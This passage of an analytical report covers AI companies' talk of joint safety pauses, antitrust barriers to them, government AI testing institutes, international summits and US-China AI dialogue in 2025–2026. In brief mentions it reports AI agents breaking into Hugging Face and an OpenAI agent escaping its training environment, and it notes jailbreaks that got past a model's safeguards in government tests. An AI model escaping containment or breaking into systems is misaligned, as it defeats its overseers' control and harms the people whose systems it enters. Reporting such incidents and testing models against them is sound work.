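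Kaplan presented his objections as problems that a complete system would have to solve, so the companies were still negotiating in public over how to measure a limit and were far from agreeing on one. But two fierce competitors had disclosed commercially sensitive technical data within twelve days of each other, saying the purpose was to make AI safer. These disclosures are good evidence for Sutskever's forecast about sharing, and better evidence than the private exchanges in the Frontier Model Forum, because anyone can inspect them.

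### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, but they hold a few kinds illegal without considering the justification, including agreements between competitors to restrict output. Felstead argues that a joint pause could look exactly like such an agreement, because rival companies would be agreeing not to develop or sell certain products.

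The legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. A company that pauses by its own decision faces little risk because it has made no agreement. A formal pact carries the highest risk. If each company contracts separately with the same auditor, who tests the models and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend but could still count as coordination. The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, would also help to prove that an illegal agreement exists.

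Arguing that an agreement is needed for safety might not protect the companies in court. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by individual states.

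Pachocki's proposal seems to take account of this. As Kaplan describes it, each lab would adopt common limits individually, which moves the plan towards the safer end of Felstead's scale. But a court might still see an agreement if each company made its promise conditional on the others'.

Companies can more easily defend sharing safety information, since a warning about a jailbreak doesn't take a product off the market. Lehane cited airlines, which are allowed to share sensitive information for safety. The Obama administration also clarified that companies can exchange information to defend against cyberattacks, and some experts think this guidance already covers much of what AI companies want to do.

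In July, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act (S.5105), which would give AI companies antitrust exemptions to make safety coordination easier. Judging by its title, the bill is better suited to sharing warnings than to agreements to hold back models. In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune said that passing any AI legislation in the near term would be challenging.

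A law that required every company to stop at the same point would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. Amodei moved toward this approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out principles for legislation. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), one of these principles is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

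### A safety pact or a cartel?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, thinks the leading companies are using fear to gain control of the rules. He called their plan "a cartel by another name". Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, was also "deeply suspicious". He objected to the combination of requests because new regulation would make it harder for challengers to enter the market, and an exemption would let the established companies coordinate behind that barrier.

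Lehane replied that he did not expect OpenAI to need an antitrust waiver, and Altman said that it could address safety without waiting for one. These replies answer Ferguson's objection only for modest kinds of cooperation. Amodei wanted to limit the pace itself, and wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should police itself when Anthropic is winning that race. A speed limit could help the leader stay ahead.

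A company can sincerely fear a catastrophe and also profit from a slowdown, so the critics' suspicion does not show that the danger is invented. In Sutskever's theory, self-interest is supposed to drive the cooperation. But outsiders have good reason to want someone other than the companies to decide when a limit begins and ends.

### What the companies did while they talked

The race continued, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 by July and reached GPT-6.2 by November, with a stronger model in use internally. On the day of the White House Accord, it announced products meant to make AI more capable and independent, and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors. Basu reports that a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing contained both a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". However, Altman postponed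 OpenAI's listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions", which is at least a small commercial sacrifice.

The companies' safety policies also take competition into account. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its models need, so that it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to stop training more capable models whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, arguing that stopping alone would do little good while competitors continued.

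Under both these policies and Anthropic's June offer, how careful a company is can depend on how careful its rivals are. This makes a joint slowdown possible, but one reckless release could also lead several companies to lower their standards.

### Growing capability or a frightening incident?

Sutskever had predicted that increasingly capable AI would change how companies behave, and much of what companies said in 2026 fits this prediction. Anthropic made its offer before the public knew of the Hugging Face incident, out of concern about AI that speeds up AI research. The July signatories gave the same reason for their request. Amodei's first argument in September was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer.

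Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, identifies the incident as the motivation for Amodei's essay and quotes Amodei's worry that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers. Nolan reports that the incident also appeared to have caused widespread alarm in the labs before the July statement. David Krueger, an AI researcher, suggested to her that many signatories felt a general unease with many causes.

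OpenAI acted alone when it paused training after the Hugging Face breach. It did so again in September, when it paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment. OpenAI said the September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

The two explanations overlap, since a weaker model could not have broken into Hugging Face. An incident may just be how people come to feel a capability they had known about only in the abstract. Sutskever similarly said in 2025 that AI must be seen to be believed. But if companies stop only after an accident, a joint slowdown may depend on one that frightens several of them at once and still leaves time to act.

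## Cooperation between governments on AI safety

Sutskever expected competing companies to share technical safety information and said governments "may even" do the same. This is much narrower than predicting that governments will cooperate on AI in general, since a government can sign a declaration or open talks without telling a rival anything technical.

### Testing models together

The UK and the US each launched an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, in early November 2023. They agreed in April 2024 to develop tests together, and by the end of that year they had examined two models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Publicly known jailbreaks got past Sonnet's built-in safeguards in most cases. o1 solved 45% of the US institute's cybersecurity challenges, while the best of the models it was compared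 with solved 35%.

The UK and US governments pooled technical work on unreleased models, which is more than OpenAI and Anthropic did in their joint evaluation the following summer. But the two countries have shared intelligence since the Second World War and hardly compete the way those companies do, so their cooperation can be explained without fear of AGI.

In November 2024 the institutes formed an international network. The British institute lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US (UK AISI, 2026). China is not a member.

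The network's first three joint exercises were largely about how to test. In the first, several institutes gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same tests of general knowledge, faithfulness to a given text and ability in several languages. They found that small differences in set-up could change the scores. In the second, early in 2025, they checked whether Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 refused harmful requests in ten languages. The safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and people still had to check the automatic graders. The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents for fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive data. The testers learned that they had to read an agent's full record of actions to understand why it had passed or failed.

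These findings are modest, but they matter because no limit on capabilities can work until everyone who measures the same model gets roughly the same result. The companies' argument over perplexity illustrates this problem. The exercises also required little from the members, because the models in the first two were already public.

The British and American institutes and the international network have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. The British body became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* reported the network's change in December 2025. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's press release *Efforts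 to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

The network's main product of 2026, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is a shared guide that begins with how to define a test's purpose and choose suitable tests. The members had reached a preliminary consensus on such questions in San Diego in December 2025. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, noted that this consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts and that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

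Sutskever's narrow claim has come true among friendly governments, since a guide to testing is technical information that helps make AI safe. Sharing such a guide is a much smaller step than telling a rival about a dangerous flaw. CAISI has also used its tests in the competition with China. In autumn 2025 it published an evaluation that rated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek as less capable and less secure than American ones.

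### Four summits

The broader claim gained early support two weeks after the talk, when the US and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England, recognising that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The British government had announced the summit in June 2023, so the talk did not prompt it. But the timing does suggest that ChatGPT had affected governments much as Sutskever thought it had affected the public.

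Three more summits followed, and none of the four produced a legally binding text.

| Summit | Who signed | What the signatories committed to |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Identify shared risks, study them scientifically and develop national policies to deal with them |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU (leaders' declaration); 27 countries and the EU (ministers' statement); China signed neither | Link up their safety institutes, and work out at what point a model's risks become severe |
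| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China; the US and the UK declined | Make AI widely accessible, trustworthy and environmentally sustainable |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | Support voluntary projects to spread access to AI and share tools for making it trustworthy |

The number of signatories grew as the texts moved away from catastrophic risk. The Seoul summit came closest to setting a real constraint, but the strictest promise there came from companies. Sixteen of them, including China's Zhipu AI, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Governments promised only to discuss thresholds. This fits Sutskever's greater confidence in companies than in governments, but Anthropic later retreated from a similar pledge of its own, so such promises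 may not last.

Britain and the US refused to sign the Paris statement for different reasons. The British government complained that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Vice President JD Vance, speaking for the US, warned against excessive regulation. Two weeks earlier, President Trump had called DeepSeek's new model, which rivalled the best American ones at a much lower reported cost, a "wake-up call" for American industry. In this case a leap in capability made a government more competitive, a possibility that Sutskever's argument leaves out.

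### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and China are the governments whose position is most like that of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they are the real test of the narrow claim. They had cooperated little before 2026. An official meeting in Geneva stalled in 2024, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). That September, China did not sign a non-binding declaration on military AI that called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons (Fortune, 2024). Two months later, President Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle with President Biden. This took a year of "grinding diplomacy", according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026).

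Unofficial contacts continued throughout. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* describes quiet meetings between Chinese and American scientists and policy experts on loss of control, cyberattacks and biological risks. These experts cannot commit their governments, but an official exchange would first need some of the work they are doing, such as agreeing on terminology.

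Official talks resumed in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said then that the United States and China would set up a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful models away from criminals and other non-state groups (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Days later, China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that the White House had not yet formally announced it.

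In September, after Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments published accounts of what they had agreed. The seventh item in the Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), provides for a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House fact sheet includes both. The fact sheet also records an agreement to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind, though the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

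The channel is the most practical thing the two governments have agreed on, and if they use it honestly, it will carry the sort of information Sutskever had in mind. But Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify an alert. In mid-November the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

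The escape of OpenAI's agents shows how hard those questions are. If the channel had existed, American officials would have had to decide whether a break-in at a private American company concerned China. They might not have known about the break-in until OpenAI disclosed it weeks later. A frank warning would also have revealed to China how capable an unreleased American model was.

On 10 November Bessent went further than the September texts, saying he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If they did, the two governments least likely to fulfil Sutskever's narrow claim would have fulfilled it. So far only one official has said he expects this, and the Chinese list includes only an exchange of views. *US Treasury Secretary Scott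 Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump gave no details. According to the Chinese account, quoted in Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

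The most striking announcement came only from Bessent, who told CNBC the day after the meeting that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no mention of this agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Its scope is also uncertain, because Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions" in the remarks quoted in Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The second version would allow armies to let AI choose targets in a small drone strike without human involvement. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The 2024 understanding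 covered only nuclear weapons, but the White House published its wording, as RBC-Ukraine's *Biden and Xi agree* shows.

### Rivalry at the same meetings

The US tightened its controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China on 17 October 2023, the day Sutskever gave his talk. In 2026 it again restricted China while preparing for talks. Fifteen days before Xi arrived in Washington, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). American companies had been pursuing the copying dispute through the Frontier Model Forum, and the accusation made it a dispute between states. In June, before the accusation, People's Daily Online (2026) had accused American institutions, companies and politicians of smearing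 China's AI industry and "deliberately erecting barriers to cooperation".

A new US chip rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Chinese companies had been getting round the export controls by renting computing power abroad. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. If the rule works, it will slow Chinese AI, but imposing a slowdown on the other side is the opposite of pacing, and it gives China a reason to doubt American motives on safety.

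Quartz (2026) reported in July that the US government was also exploring limits on American companies' use of Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, while Chinese authorities were discussing limits on foreign access to China's most capable models.

MacCarthy and Schonander propose to protect the safety talks by limiting them to an exchange of technical practices on cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems. The talks would not cover export controls or access to models. Bessent similarly said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". Separating safety from competition is probably the only way to hold such talks in 2026. It works for testing methods, which reveal little about a country's best models. A joint limit on capabilities could not be kept separate from competition, since each country would have to let the other check its data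 centres and would give up some of the advantage that chip controls are meant to secure.

### Whether growing capability explains it

There is good evidence that more capable AI helped start the 2026 talks. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), written on the eve of the Beijing summit, argued that dialogue could now succeed where earlier attempts had failed. New models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Chinese models would probably soon be able to do the same. Bessent had warned that AI could enable large-scale attacks on American banks. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said in November that the need for "new areas of risk management" would grow as the technology advanced, a view consistent with Sutskever's.

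Each side also had a less flattering explanation for the other's interest. Bessent told CNBC in May that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the US was ahead. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had called for talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. If either is right, one government sought talks because it feared its rival, and its interest in cooperation could fade if it caught up.

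Sutskever expected each new generation of AI to push people further towards collaboration, which only partly matches what governments did. They moved towards cooperation in 2023 and 2024, backed away in 2025 and moved closer again in 2026, while the models improved throughout. Trump's return to office and the shock of DeepSeek explain the retreat better than anything in Sutskever's argument. His revised view of November 2025, that AI did not yet feel powerful even to the people building it, fits this pattern better, because officials could see how the 2026 models affected computer security.

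Even then, the same evidence led the same officials both to talk to China and to try to stay ahead of it. In the interview in which he announced the military understanding, Bessent also described American labs' technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. So far, efforts to stay ahead have produced a licensing rule with legal force, while efforts to cooperate have produced a dialogue, a channel without published rules and a promise that only one side has described.
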